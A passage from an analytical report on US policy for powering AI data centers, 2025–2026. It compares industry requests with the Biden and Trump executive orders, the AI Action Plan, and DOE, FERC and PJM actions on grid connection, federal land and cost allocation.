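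The one-year goal came from Texas. Chilson and Smith wrote that the main Texas grid added 25 GW of capacity between 2021 and 2023, while PJM, the next fastest, added 15 GW. They gave this explanation for the difference:

1. PJM pays power plants to be available in the future. Before a plant can connect, PJM studies whether the grid can handle its output, and the plant may have to wait for expensive upgrades.
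2. Texas pays plants only for the electricity they produce. It lets them connect sooner and orders them to cut their output when the grid cannot take it all.

The Texas method saves time on studies and upgrades but does not shorten the wait for transformers, so one year is unrealistic for many projects unless the developer has ordered equipment well in advance.

On permits, Chilson and Smith wanted agencies to adopt all of one another's categorical exclusions and to open federal land to every kind of energy project. They noted that the most detailed environmental reviews completed in 2024 had taken a median of 2.2 years, although the legal limit is two years. Like Google, they warned about China and gave no date for AGI.

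### Conditions and objections

The Edison Electric Institute supported faster construction as long as data centers paid for the services and facilities they use. It warned that building AI quickly could harm utilities' existing customers. It also defended the states' role in regulating utilities and wanted federal programs to encourage states to accept data centers. Anthropic's later proposal to let the Department of Energy override some state decisions on power lines would be hard to reconcile with that defense of the states' role. The technology companies have since moved closer to the utilities' position on cost. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) reports that in March 2026 seven of them, including Google, Meta and xAI, pledged to cover more of their data centers' energy costs.

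Other respondents wanted limits on AI's demand for power, or better information about it. The Greenlining Institute's *Comment Letter* called for energy efficiency standards and transparency requirements, which it described as a foundation for innovation. Efficiency standards could reduce the number of new power plants, although companies might use the savings to run more AI. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, asked for access to data on the resources AI uses, according to Axios. This data would help outsiders check claims like Anthropic's 50 GW, which rest partly on unpublished company projections.

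After the Action Plan came out, Alys Campaigne, who leads the Southern Environmental Law Center's climate initiative, accused the administration of creating "a fake sense of urgency" to remove public safeguards, Inside Climate News reports. The center pointed to South Memphis, where residents and activists alleged that xAI had run gas turbines for more than a year without the right permits. The utilities' forecasts suggest that the growth in demand was real, but we can't use them to decide how much public review the country should give up to meet it.

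### Which requests came only with a date

The table compares the responses to the March 2025 consultation, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the bottom for reference. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the Data Center Coalition rely on press accounts, so where an entry says "none reported", the filing may still include something the press didn't mention.

| Respondent | AGI or a date for advanced AI | Power figure and its source | Permits | Transmission and grid connection | Finance |
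|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mentions AGI under security standards; no date | Nearly 40 GW of growth worldwide, 2024–2026 (SemiAnalysis) | General reform | Transmission reform, better planning, linked regional grids | Government help with investment risk |
| Microsoft | None reported | None reported | Faster federal permits | Modernized grid | None reported |
| Amazon | None reported | None reported | Simpler rules for nuclear projects | Simpler rules for transmission upgrades | None reported |
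| Meta | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Data Center Coalition | None reported | None reported | NEPA overhaul, federal land, less time to sue | On-site power | None reported |
| Nvidia | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| xAI | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Edison Electric Institute | None | Up to 9.1% of US electricity by 2030 (EPRI) | Fewer regulatory delays | Faster connections for power plants | Grants, loan guarantees, tax credits |
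| Abundance Institute | None | None for AI | Wider exclusions, federal land | One year to connect | None |
| Anthropic | Late 2026 or 2027 | 50 GW by 2027 (its own) | Faster permits | Faster approvals | Loan guarantees (July) |
| OpenAI | "Approaches" AGI; no date | None | Economic zones | Transmission act | Backstops |

Anthropic was the only respondent to include a dated forecast of powerful AI with its requests, and the only one to propose a national target for AI's power supply by a specific year. Other respondents asked for faster permits, more transmission and public money without such a forecast.

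Even Anthropic's numerical target is weak evidence that its forecast of advanced AI influenced its requests. Anthropic based the target on the size of training runs, and OpenAI later proposed its own numerical target without giving a date for AGI.

The forecast of advanced AI may have had more effect on the scale of the requests. If the United States accounted for half of the worldwide growth that Google cited, it would have added about 10 GW a year for AI. Anthropic's March target works out to about 18 GW a year. But Google was citing someone else's older projection, and a company that expected 5 GW training runs would have asked for more than Google did, whatever it thought about AGI.

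Nor did the forecast produce the tightest deadline for grid connections, since the Abundance Institute's one-year goal came from looking at Texas.

The companies' private reasons are harder to judge, because they were writing for an administration that had made its preferences clear. Platformer noticed that the word "safety" appeared only once in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and not at all in Meta's, a few weeks after Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety." A company that expected AGI within three years could likewise have left out its forecast and written about China to suit the administration. The filings therefore show which arguments were enough to support a request on paper, but not why each company wanted it. The clearest sign that an official had accepted Anthropic's forecast would have been the adoption of a dated target for AI's power supply, which only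 Anthropic had requested.

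## Which requests reached the July 2025 AI Action Plan and executive order?

In July 2025 the Trump administration adopted most of what AI companies had requested on federal land and environmental review, and part of what they wanted on finance and the grid. It did not adopt Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target, OpenAI's economic zones, or either company's ideas for using the Defense Production Act. Many of the adopted measures resemble those in an order President Biden signed six days before leaving office. Biden's order included a date by which data centers on federal land should be running, but Trump revoked the order and did not set a new date.

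### Biden's order and its dates

Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) on January 14, about three weeks before OSTP asked the public for ideas. It created a program for leasing federal land to companies that wanted to build "frontier AI data centers," meaning ones able to develop models that roughly match or surpass the best of their time. The main dates were:

- **February 28, 2025:** the Departments of Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites, if possible.
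- **June 30, 2025:** the two departments announce the winning developers.
- **End of 2025:** agencies issue all the permits needed for construction.
- **January 1, 2026:** developers start building.
- **December 31, 2027:** the data centers run at full capacity.

Anthropic's planning years come closest to the dates in Biden's order. Its March target was for 2027. It later expected to use a 2 GW site that year, which would need permits in 2025, as in Biden's schedule. The order allowed two years for construction, the top of Anthropic's range of 18 to 24 months. It does not mention 2030, the year OpenAI cited repeatedly.

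The resemblance does not show that Biden's staff planned around a forecast of powerful AI. Biden signed the order seven weeks before Anthropic filed its forecast with OSTP. Officials did know something about the companies' electricity plans, because a White House assessment released the same day as the order noted that leading developers' internal forecasts of power use were higher than the public ones. But the order does not mention AGI, and it defines a frontier data center relative to the state of the art, so a site would qualify whether or not anyone built powerful AI by 2027.

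Biden justified the speed by saying that competitors were "racing to take the lead." The dates also seem to depend on how long each kind of project takes to build. For nuclear power, the order called for a list of sites that could serve data centers by the end of 2035.

The permit schedule was very ambitious. Agencies would have had six months after choosing a developer to issue its permits. According to the assessment, a full environmental impact statement took about four years on average, and a wetlands permit one and a half to two years. Companies could seek these approvals at the same time, and the order allowed agencies to finish later if the law required it.

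After Trump took office, the Department of Energy kept almost the same dates in its April 2025 request for information on DOE land. The department therefore had a federal precedent for the 2027 date and did not need to take it from Anthropic's forecast.

Biden's order also resembles much of what Anthropic proposed in July. Both would have leased Defense and Energy Department land through a competition, used nearby Bureau of Land Management land for power plants, and studied the general effects of data centers in advance. Both would also have used the Energy Department's powers to help build transmission lines, and had the government buy transformers to give manufacturers more certainty about demand. Anthropic and the Biden administration could have gotten these ideas from each other or from a common source.

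By July, Anthropic was asking Trump for many of the measures in Biden's order, but without most of its conditions. Biden's order required developers to buy enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour, pay all the costs, cooperate with the government's AI Safety Institute on testing their models, and plan to offer spare computing power to startups.

### What the Action Plan recommends

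The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) devotes the second of its three parts to infrastructure. The president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and acting national security adviser Marco Rubio signed the introduction. The plan recommends actions to federal agencies, so most of its proposals needed an order, a rule or a budget to take effect.

The recommendations on permits are the most specific. The White House wanted new NEPA categorical exclusions for data centers and for agencies to adopt one another's existing exclusions where possible. It called for looser regulations under the main air, water and hazardous waste laws. It also wanted agencies with a lot of land to identify sites for data centers and the power plants that serve them.

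It also recommended exploring a nationwide permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which covers construction that fills in wetlands and streams. With a nationwide permit, the Army Corps of Engineers approves a whole type of project in advance. The White House wanted the permit to cover sites large enough for a modern AI data center and to let developers build without first notifying the Corps. Anthropic had proposed a nationwide permit two days earlier but had not asked for the exemption from notice.

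The four recommendations on the grid are much vaguer. None names a lead agency or sets a deadline, whereas most of the plan's recommendations on training workers name the departments responsible. They are:

1. Keep existing power plants from closing too early, and consider using backup generators when demand peaks.
2. Get more out of existing transmission lines, and look for ways for large customers to manage their use when the grid is under strain.
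3. Connect "reliable, dispatchable" power plants as quickly as possible, and change power markets to reward them.
4. Write a strategic blueprint for the grid.

Parts of this match the labs' filings. Anthropic had asked for looser limits on backup generators, and both it and OpenAI had suggested faster connections for data centers that could reduce their electricity demand. But the White House did not promise those data centers faster connections, and it did not propose a program of new long-distance transmission lines or a way around state approval of them.

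The plan also includes measures that the companies had less reason to request. The White House wanted AI data centers to use American computing products and to keep out equipment from foreign adversaries. These measures could protect data centers from sabotage but also slow construction if American suppliers were short of a component.

### What Trump ordered

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which directs federal agencies to carry out part of the plan. The order covers any data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. It also covers "components," which include power plants, transmission lines, gas pipelines, transformers and chips, and the factories that make them.

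A project qualifies for help in any of four ways:

- The sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- The project adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The $500 million test matters mostly for components. The order defines data centers as needing more than 100 megawatts, so they will normally qualify on load alone. A transformer factory uses far less electricity and would need to qualify by cost or designation.

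The 100-megawatt threshold is one-fiftieth of the power of the 5-gigawatt site Anthropic expected to use in 2028, and about as much as the largest training runs drew in 2025. Trump therefore offered ordinary large data centers the same help as the few giant training sites that concerned Anthropic most.

Trump told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to provide financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax breaks and offtake agreements. In an offtake agreement, a buyer promises to purchase what a project produces, similar to the federal purchase commitments OpenAI had proposed. Other agencies had to report any existing funds they could use. The order provides no new money, and all of its measures are subject to what Congress appropriates.

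The July order listed loan guarantees as an option for qualifying projects, including data centers. That option is hard to reconcile with the administration's refusal in November to consider a bailout or backstop for AI companies. An official could consistently support a guarantee for a new project and refuse to rescue a failing company, but a guarantee would still leave taxpayers with some of the loss if the project failed.

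**Environmental review.** Agencies had ten days to identify existing categorical exclusions that could help data center projects. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality would then work with them on new ones. Trump also told agencies to presume that federal funding does not trigger NEPA review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. If a 1 GW data center costs about $50 billion, the government could lend it almost $25 billion under this presumption. The presumption goes well beyond the exclusions Anthropic had proposed. It would help projects on private land most, because leasing federal land is a separate federal action that can itself require review.

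FAST-41, part of a 2015 transportation law, lets a federal council publish a project's permit schedule online and coordinate the agencies involved. Under Trump's order, the council could list a qualifying data center within 30 days of an agency's request, then try to move it into the program's fuller oversight. For projects under that fuller oversight, the law also shortens the usual deadline for suing over a federal permit from six years to two, though the Data Center Coalition had wanted a five-month deadline. FAST-41 tracks federal approvals and cannot make a county decide a zoning case.

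**Pollution, water and wildlife.** The Environmental Protection Agency would change its rules to speed up permits and find polluted industrial sites that developers could reuse. The Army had 180 days, until January 19, 2026, to review whether data centers needed their own nationwide water permit. Agencies would hold one endangered species consultation covering common construction work for the next ten years, instead of a separate one for each site. Anthropic had wanted a similar advance study for data centers under NEPA.

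**Federal and military land.** In May, OpenAI proposed a public solicitation for private companies to build, run and eventually dismantle AI infrastructure on federal land. Trump's order requires competition only for leases on military bases, which the Defense Department would grant when the secretary considered it necessary or desirable. The Interior and Energy Departments would authorize projects on suitable sites in consultation with industry and the Commerce Department.

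The order also revoked Biden's. The two differ most on dates, money and conditions:

| | Biden's Order 14141 | Trump's Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | At least three each from Defense and Energy, if possible | Not given |
| Permits | By the end of 2025 | No date |
| Full operation | By December 31, 2027 | No date |
| Power supply | New clean power, matched hourly | Names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
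| Cost | Developers pay | Federal loans, grants and tax incentives possible |
| Testing of AI models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned |

Trump's order better suited companies that wanted fewer conditions and more financial help, while Biden's offered more, at least as written, to companies that needed a site by a particular date.

### The requests compared with the federal texts

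The table compares the main requests with the plan and Order 14318. "July" marks requests that Anthropic did not publish in detail until two days before both documents came out.

| Request | Who asked | In the plan or order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 additional GW for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | No capacity target | Absent |
| Federal land for data centers and power plants | Anthropic, OpenAI, Data Center Coalition | Agencies identify sites and offer leases or other authorizations | Adopted |
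| NEPA categorical exclusions | Anthropic (July), OpenAI, Abundance Institute | New exclusions and wider use of existing ones | Adopted |
| National security exemption from NEPA | Anthropic (July), OpenAI | None | Absent |
| Advance environmental study of data centers | Anthropic (July) | Advance consultation on endangered species only | Partly adopted |
| Nationwide wetlands permit for data centers | Anthropic (July) | Army reviews the need for one | Partly adopted |
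| Firm schedules and coordination for federal permits | Anthropic, Microsoft | FAST-41 | Adopted |
| Federal approval of power lines in place of states | Anthropic (July) | None | Absent |
| National Transmission Highway Act | OpenAI | None; the plan favors upgrading existing lines | Absent |
| Faster grid connections | Anthropic (July), Edison Electric Institute, Abundance Institute | Priority for dispatchable power plants, with no time limit | Partly adopted |
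| Loans, guarantees and purchase agreements | OpenAI, Edison Electric Institute, Anthropic (July, mainly for energy projects and suppliers) | Commerce Department initiative, with no new money | Partly adopted |
| AI economic zones | OpenAI; the Center for a New American Security proposed similar zones | None | Absent |
| Defense Production Act orders | OpenAI for equipment; Anthropic (July) for grid connections, as a last resort | None for power or data centers | Absent |
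| Reserves of transformers and turbines | Anthropic (July) | None | Absent |
| Training for electricians and other trades | Anthropic (July), Google, Microsoft | Apprenticeships and industry-led training | Adopted |
| Free choice of power sources, including solar | Anthropic (July) | Support for a list that omits solar and wind | Partly adopted |

This report classifies four requests as adopted, five as partly adopted and seven as absent. These totals depend on how one divides the requests, so they matter less than what the adopted requests have in common. All four extend things the government already did: leasing land, excluding projects from review, tracking permits and supporting apprenticeships.

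Most of the requests left out would have been harder to carry out. Congress would have had to pass OpenAI's proposed transmission act, and states would have had to agree to OpenAI's proposed zones. Federal approval of transmission lines would have taken decisions away from state regulators, many of them in Republican states. A priority order under the Defense Production Act would have pushed other customers back in the queue for turbines and transformers. The plan does recommend using that act's Title III, on production, to support advanced manufacturing, so the White House did not object to the act altogether.

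A 50-gigawatt target faced none of these obstacles, because the White House could have written it into the plan without a new law, a state's consent or any immediate cost. Anthropic noted in July that Trump had already signed an order aiming for 300 GW of new nuclear power by 2050, but he set no gigawatt target with a deadline for AI.

Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response to OSTP. For energy, that is mostly right if "reflected" means "matched." In March Anthropic made five requests in support of its target. The administration adopted two, on federal permits and federal land. It came close to meeting a third, that the government consider directing existing funds to energy projects, by telling agencies to find money they could already use. It did less on the other two, which were faster approval of transmission lines and work with state and local governments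 on permits.

### The reasons officials gave

Order 14318 does not mention AGI, powerful AI or any forecast of when either might arrive. It sets no national gigawatt target or deadline for data centers to be running. Trump's stated aim was to "vault the United States further into the lead" in manufacturing processes and technologies important to security, prosperity and science. That sentence is clearly about international competition, but the order does not name China.

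The executive order's deadlines, of 10, 30 or 180 days, are all for paperwork. Its longest period is the ten years of construction covered by the consultation on endangered species, which is sensible for a long building program but unrelated to a forecast of advanced AI in 2026 or 2027.

The Action Plan is much longer and contains more about what AI might do, but it doesn't mention AGI either. It gives no gigawatt figure or future year for any of its goals, so Anthropic's 2027 date and OpenAI's 2030 date are both absent. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from a database of AI laws and policies, has the plan's three main parts as searchable text.

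The White House mainly relied on the rivalry argument. In its introduction, America's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race and says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its infrastructure section opens by contrasting American electricity capacity, which has stagnated since the 1970s, with China's rapid grid expansion. OpenAI and Anthropic had both cited China's construction to argue for building quickly.

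The AI Action Plan says American rules make it almost impossible to build "with the speed that is required," but does not explain why that speed is required. This is the closest it comes to an argument based on when advanced AI will arrive. A reader who expected powerful AI in 2027 could take the phrase as agreement, but so could someone worried only about China or rising electricity demand.

Officials expected AI to become much more capable. They predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once." They justified secure data centers for the military and intelligence agencies partly by the "vastly expanded capabilities" that future systems could have, and warned that the most powerful systems might create new national security risks "in the near future." These forecasts are too vague to use in deciding how much power capacity to build by 2027.

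Other parts of *America's AI Action Plan* suggest less certainty about what was coming. The White House wanted a new research hub at the Labor Department to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels." It also wrote that the bottleneck to realizing AI's potential was "not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption, especially by large organizations. On the plan's web page, officials added that economic growth ultimately comes from how technology is used.

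Brad Smith of Microsoft had made a similar case to the Senate in May. If adoption is the main problem, the country needs many data centers over many years to serve hospitals, factories and offices. That is a good reason to speed up permitting, but it doesn't make it especially important to have a 5 GW training site by a particular year. The 100-megawatt threshold in Trump's order suits this broader buildout better than it suits Anthropic's plan for a few giant sites.

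### Solar, wind and "dispatchable baseload"

The July documents also differed from the companies' requests on which power plants to support. Order 14318 lists natural gas turbines and equipment for coal, nuclear and geothermal power, followed by "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources." Operators can turn a dispatchable plant up or down as needed, and a baseload plant runs steadily for long periods. Solar and wind farms can't do either on their own, because their output depends on the weather.

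Anthropic had asked for an "all of the above" approach to energy in July. It wrote that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical sources for training sites over the next few years, and warned that favoring some sources over others could make American AI less competitive. OpenAI wanted its economic zones to cover new wind farms, solar arrays and dormant nuclear reactors, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI economic zones for data center permitting*.

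The order does not forbid data centers from using solar power. A developer could argue that a solar farm with batteries counts as dispatchable, or that it falls under "energy infrastructure," a broader phrase elsewhere in the definition. But the examples given for that phrase are items such as power lines, pipelines and transformers, and the order lists power plants separately. The text covers gas plants, but a solar farm would qualify only if officials interpreted the definition generously.

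Biden's order had restricted companies' choice of power source in the opposite direction. Developers on federal sites could count gas plants toward their clean power requirement only if the plants captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Each president's restrictions followed his existing energy policy.

Trump's restriction fits Anthropic's schedule particularly badly. Anthropic estimated that solar farms and batteries would be the quickest power sources to build, so officials trying to open as many sites as possible by early 2028 would have given solar and batteries high priority.

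## What did agencies do about grid connection, federal land and cost after July 2025?

In October 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) took up the companies' request for faster grid connections and proposed one national rule. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) instead told six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their own rules. Five submitted proposals in November 2026, but the new rules were still not final. By then officials were arguing at least as much about who would pay for data centers as about how quickly they could connect.

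### DOE's proposal to FERC

Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the proposal in an October 23 letter to FERC's commissioners, *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025). He relied on Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for a decision. Wright chose April 30, 2026. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Invokes Rare Authority to Direct FERC to Accelerate Grid Access* explains that FERC did not have to adopt the rule.

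With the letter, Wright sent an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an outline that an agency publishes for comment before it drafts a rule. It set out 14 principles for connecting customers that use more than 20 megawatts. These were the most important for data centers:

- Large customers would pay a standard deposit for a grid study, prove that their projects were ready, and pay a penalty if they withdrew, much as developers of power plants already do.
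- Grid operators would study new customers and new power plants together, since a plant beside a data center can make some new lines unnecessary.
- Customers that could cut their demand when the grid was short might get a study within 60 days.
- Customers would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that the study assigned to them, though they might get part of it back as credits.

The legal basis was less certain. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, while states regulate retail sales, including what a utility charges a data center. A data center that buys retail power but connects directly to a high-voltage interstate line does not fall clearly under either jurisdiction. Wright acknowledged that FERC had not regulated such connections, but argued that it could. He proposed leaving retail sales, local distribution and the location of power plants to the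 states.

Mark Christie, a Republican former chairman of FERC who had also been a state regulator in Virginia, called the plan "an unprecedented expansion of federal control." The Supreme Court had considered a related question in *New York v. FERC* (2002), when it let FERC decline to regulate transmission that utilities sell together with retail power. The majority did not decide whether FERC could have regulated it. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in a partial dissent that FERC might have to, and DOE quoted him in its proposal. A dissent has no legal force, so FERC would have had to defend a national rule without a clear precedent.

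FERC gave the public until November 14 to comment and until November 28 to reply. It received more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, by the law firm White & Case. CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?* lists utilities, data center developers, power producers and state regulators among the commenters.

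OpenAI, which had welcomed the proposal in its October letter to the White House, also filed reply comments, which it began by calling the proceeding "a defining moment for America's electric grid and industrial future." Its other policy papers make the same appeal to industrial growth.

### Six regional orders instead of one national rule

On April 16, 2026, two weeks before Wright's deadline, FERC announced that it would act by June. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Deputy Secretary Danly Commends FERC Action on Large Load Interconnection Reform* (2026), James Danly, a former FERC chairman, said the announcement showed that the commission was committed to carrying out Wright's directive.

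On June 18, seven weeks after the deadline, FERC sent a "show cause" order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates, rather than issuing the national rule. The six are PJM in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, MISO in the central United States, SPP in the Great Plains, and the operators for California, New York and New England. A grid operator runs the transmission network for many utilities under a tariff, a public document that sets out prices and terms. Each order gave the operator and the owners of its power lines 60 days to show that their tariff already treated large customers fairly, or to propose changes.

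FERC said a single rule would not be the most efficient approach because the six regions differ too much. SPP already offered a 90-day study for large customers that brought their own power supply, and FERC singled it out in a fact sheet. In some other regions, utilities ran the studies under one-off agreements, and the tariff did not describe the process.

The regional approach also avoided much of the dispute with the states. FERC relied on Section 206 of the Federal Power Act, its established power to correct unfair transmission tariffs, and did not claim new authority over customers' connections. Commissioner Judy Chang hoped that this would "assuage concerns raised by our state colleagues." Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use more of its authority "if our hand is forced."

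| | DOE's proposal, October 2025 | FERC's orders, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | National | Six regions |
| Legal basis | New federal authority over large customers' connections | Existing authority over transmission tariffs |
| Size of customer | More than 20 MW | 50 MW or more, on lines above 69 kilovolts |
| Length of study | Possibly 60 days, for customers that can cut demand | 60 to 90 days |
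| Grid upgrades | Customer pays the full assigned cost, perhaps with credits | Customer guarantees a minimum payment, with the amount still to be settled |
| Customers that can cut demand | Faster studies | New kinds of transmission service |

The higher threshold of 50 megawatts in FERC's orders makes little difference to the companies' plans, since a 2-gigawatt training site is 40 times that size. Many ordinary data centers and factories also exceed the threshold.

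The limit to six regions matters more, because much of the West and Southeast has no regional operator and most of Texas has a separate grid that is largely outside FERC's control. In July 2025 Anthropic had proposed putting training sites on federal land mainly in the West, where the June orders would often not apply. FERC left the national proceeding open to deal with other regions later. Its chairman, Laura Swett, encouraged utilities in those regions to propose their own changes in the meantime.

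White & Case also sees a legal risk because FERC built its record mostly from comments on a national proposal. A court may want evidence about each operator before it accepts that the operator's tariff is unfair.

### How a large customer would connect

FERC's findings in June were preliminary, and the operators can propose different ways to meet them. If they follow the orders closely, a 500-megawatt data center would connect roughly as follows:

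1. The developer applies and shows that the project is ready to build. The requirements get stricter as the study goes on, and the developer has to disclose any similar requests it has made elsewhere.
2. The grid operator or utility finishes its study in 60 to 90 days. It considers cheaper alternatives to new lines, such as adjusting a line's limit to match the weather, and explains why if it rejects them.
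3. The developer signs an agreement to pay at least a minimum amount toward the transmission system, and backs it with a financial guarantee based on the megawatts requested.
4. While the utility builds any upgrades, the data center can use an interim service, on condition that it draws less power when the grid is under strain.
5. Once the upgrades are complete, the data center can pay for enough transmission to meet its maximum demand, or reserve a smaller amount and install equipment that keeps it below that limit.

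The disclosure rule in the first step is aimed at the double counting that London Economics International had criticized. The 60- to 90-day limit would also save developers about half a year with operators whose studies now take about nine months.

The interim service could save more time than the shorter study, because upgrades take years to build. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for faster connections for flexible customers. FERC came closer to granting that request than the White House had in the AI Action Plan.

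FERC was tougher on data centers with their own power plants. In some regions, older rules let customers subtract an on-site plant's output from their demand when grid operators calculated transmission charges. A 500-megawatt data center with a 500-megawatt gas plant might then pay almost nothing for transmission, even though it would depend on the grid whenever the plant broke down. FERC found this unfair and told operators to allow the subtraction only for small amounts of power.

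It also wanted data centers that share a site with a power plant to pay for two services according to their total demand, even when they take no electricity from the grid. These are regulation (the constant small adjustments that keep supply equal to demand) and black start (the ability to restart the grid after a blackout). Developers that build their own plants to avoid the wait for a connection would still save time, but would save less money.

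### Who pays for the upgrades

The payment agreement is meant to put more of two costs on the developer through a guaranteed payment. If a utility spends $300 million on lines and substations for a data center that never opens, it still has to recover the money from other customers through their transmission charges. Even if the data center opens, other customers may start paying for the new lines before the data center uses any electricity.

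The additional amount depends on the minimum payment, and FERC asked for further comments on how to set it. DOE's proposal was simpler, at least on paper, because it assigned the whole cost of the upgrades to the customer that needed them. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the June order for PJM left a serious gap because it didn't address how to divide the cost of network upgrades, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

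Swett said that "free riding" by data centers was not an option, but states have more direct ways to prevent it than FERC, which does not set household rates. A state commission can, for example, put data centers in their own rate class and charge that class for the lines it needs. FERC tried to help by telling operators to publish the upgrades each large customer requires and their estimated cost.

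Some coverage of the orders gave cost at least as much attention as speed. *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers* (Tamborrino and Kirkland, 2026) described them as an investigation into how grid operators and utilities divide the cost of serving data centers. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* instead presented them as support for the administration's plans to build AI infrastructure faster. Both descriptions are fair, because a developer can get a faster connection under the orders only by accepting more of the financial risk.

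### FERC's decisions on PJM

PJM became the main test of this bargain. FERC noted that PJM expected its region to host as much as 70 percent of future US data centers and projected 30 gigawatts of new demand by 2030. PJM had also missed its targets for spare generating capacity, so it planned a "backstop" purchase of new supply, with offers due between September 30 and October 21, 2026.

FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). PJM then postponed the purchase. DOE also intervened, in a filing at FERC that Howland calls rare (*DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026). DOE wanted PJM to be able to track whether each large project opened, shrank, was delayed or was canceled, so that the customers responsible for new power plants would pay for them. DOE had asked FERC for quicker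 connections a year earlier, and it now also wanted better protection against projects that might never need a connection.

On October 9, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan for connecting large customers. PJM had proposed an interim service and "bring your own new capacity" rules, under which data centers would supply new generation to match their demand. Customers without new generation would face cuts when power ran short. FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

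This is compatible with FERC's recent request that operators offer interim and flexible services, which give a customer cheaper or faster service with occasional interruptions. Cutting off a group of customers because they have not supplied a power plant comes much closer to deciding who is entitled to retail electricity, which is usually a state matter.

By early November the backstop purchase had shrunk. Utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might buy as little as 630 megawatts, down from its original target of 6,800 (Howland, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026).

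The purchase covers a gap between supply and demand, so a modest change in the forecast can remove most of it without a similar percentage drop in data center demand. The 91 percent cut came to 6,170 megawatts, about a fifth of the 30 gigawatts of growth that PJM had projected. Still, without the cut, PJM's customers could have spent years paying for power plants that the region turned out not to need, which helps explain why FERC and DOE were concerned about cost.

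### The operators' answers

All six operators filed reports in July on how they would secure enough power for large customers. Their full answers were due on August 17, but they could ask for up to 90 more days, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). The main proposals arrived on November 16, the first business day after a 90-day extension would have ended.

*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports that five operators submitted extensive changes to their tariffs. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) says some focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, or clearer information about costs.

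PJM proposed studying power plants and large customers in a single process. PJM (2026) estimated that this would cut the time from two years to one. Developers would get early results and have to put up money sooner, which should discourage speculative projects. States would see how much each data center added to transmission costs and could use the figures when setting rates.

One year is still at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind for large customers. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because PJM's process also covers new power plants, which take more work to study. But a data center that needs no new plant might reasonably object to waiting the extra time it takes to study one.

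The new process will also come late for the companies' plans. PJM asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, by about March 16, 2027. A one-year study that began the next day would finish in March 2028. The developer might then have to wait for grid upgrades and scarce transformers. A company that wanted power in 2028 would need to have entered the existing queue already, ordered equipment early, or found a region with a faster process. PJM's proposal would be much more useful for sites due to open around 2030.

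### The reasons for urgency

Wright called large grid connections "an urgent issue that requires prompt attention," but his letter gives no date for advanced AI. He wrote that the administration wanted to revive American manufacturing and promote AI innovation, both of which would take extraordinary amounts of electricity. For AI innovation, he cited a White House fact sheet about using AI to find cures for childhood cancer.

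He did not explain why he chose April 30, 2026. If DOE had set the date by working backward from a forecast of powerful AI in late 2026, it would have been too late to help, because utilities take far longer than eight months to build most large connections. The date makes more sense as a limit on how long FERC could spend writing a rule. Danly's warm response to the delay also suggests that nobody at DOE considered a few weeks critical.

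FERC's announcement in June is similar. It mentions the "global race on artificial intelligence" alongside national security, the innovation economy and bringing factory jobs back to the United States, but it does not say how much power the country will need for AI by a particular date. The commission was responding to applications that utilities and grid operators had already received, and it could justify new rules without predicting what AI would be able to do in 2027.

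The Institute for Progress (IFP) brought AI capabilities into the debate. After FERC announced that it would act by June, IFP argued that three developments had strengthened the case for DOE's proposal and for security standards at data centers. These included Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview and the growing harm from delay, including higher prices and pressure to build abroad.

The think tank's argument differed from the one Anthropic had made in March 2025. The think tank cited an existing model, so a commissioner could find out what it did without trusting a forecast. The argument also supports security rules more directly than it supports faster connections, because a very capable model makes it more important to protect the data centers that run it, regardless of their total capacity.

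### Federal and military land

The day after Trump signed Executive Order 14318, DOE narrowed its 16 candidate federal sites to four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force invited developers to propose data centers on land at five bases. These offers of land do not show how many megawatts developers later contracted, built or switched on.

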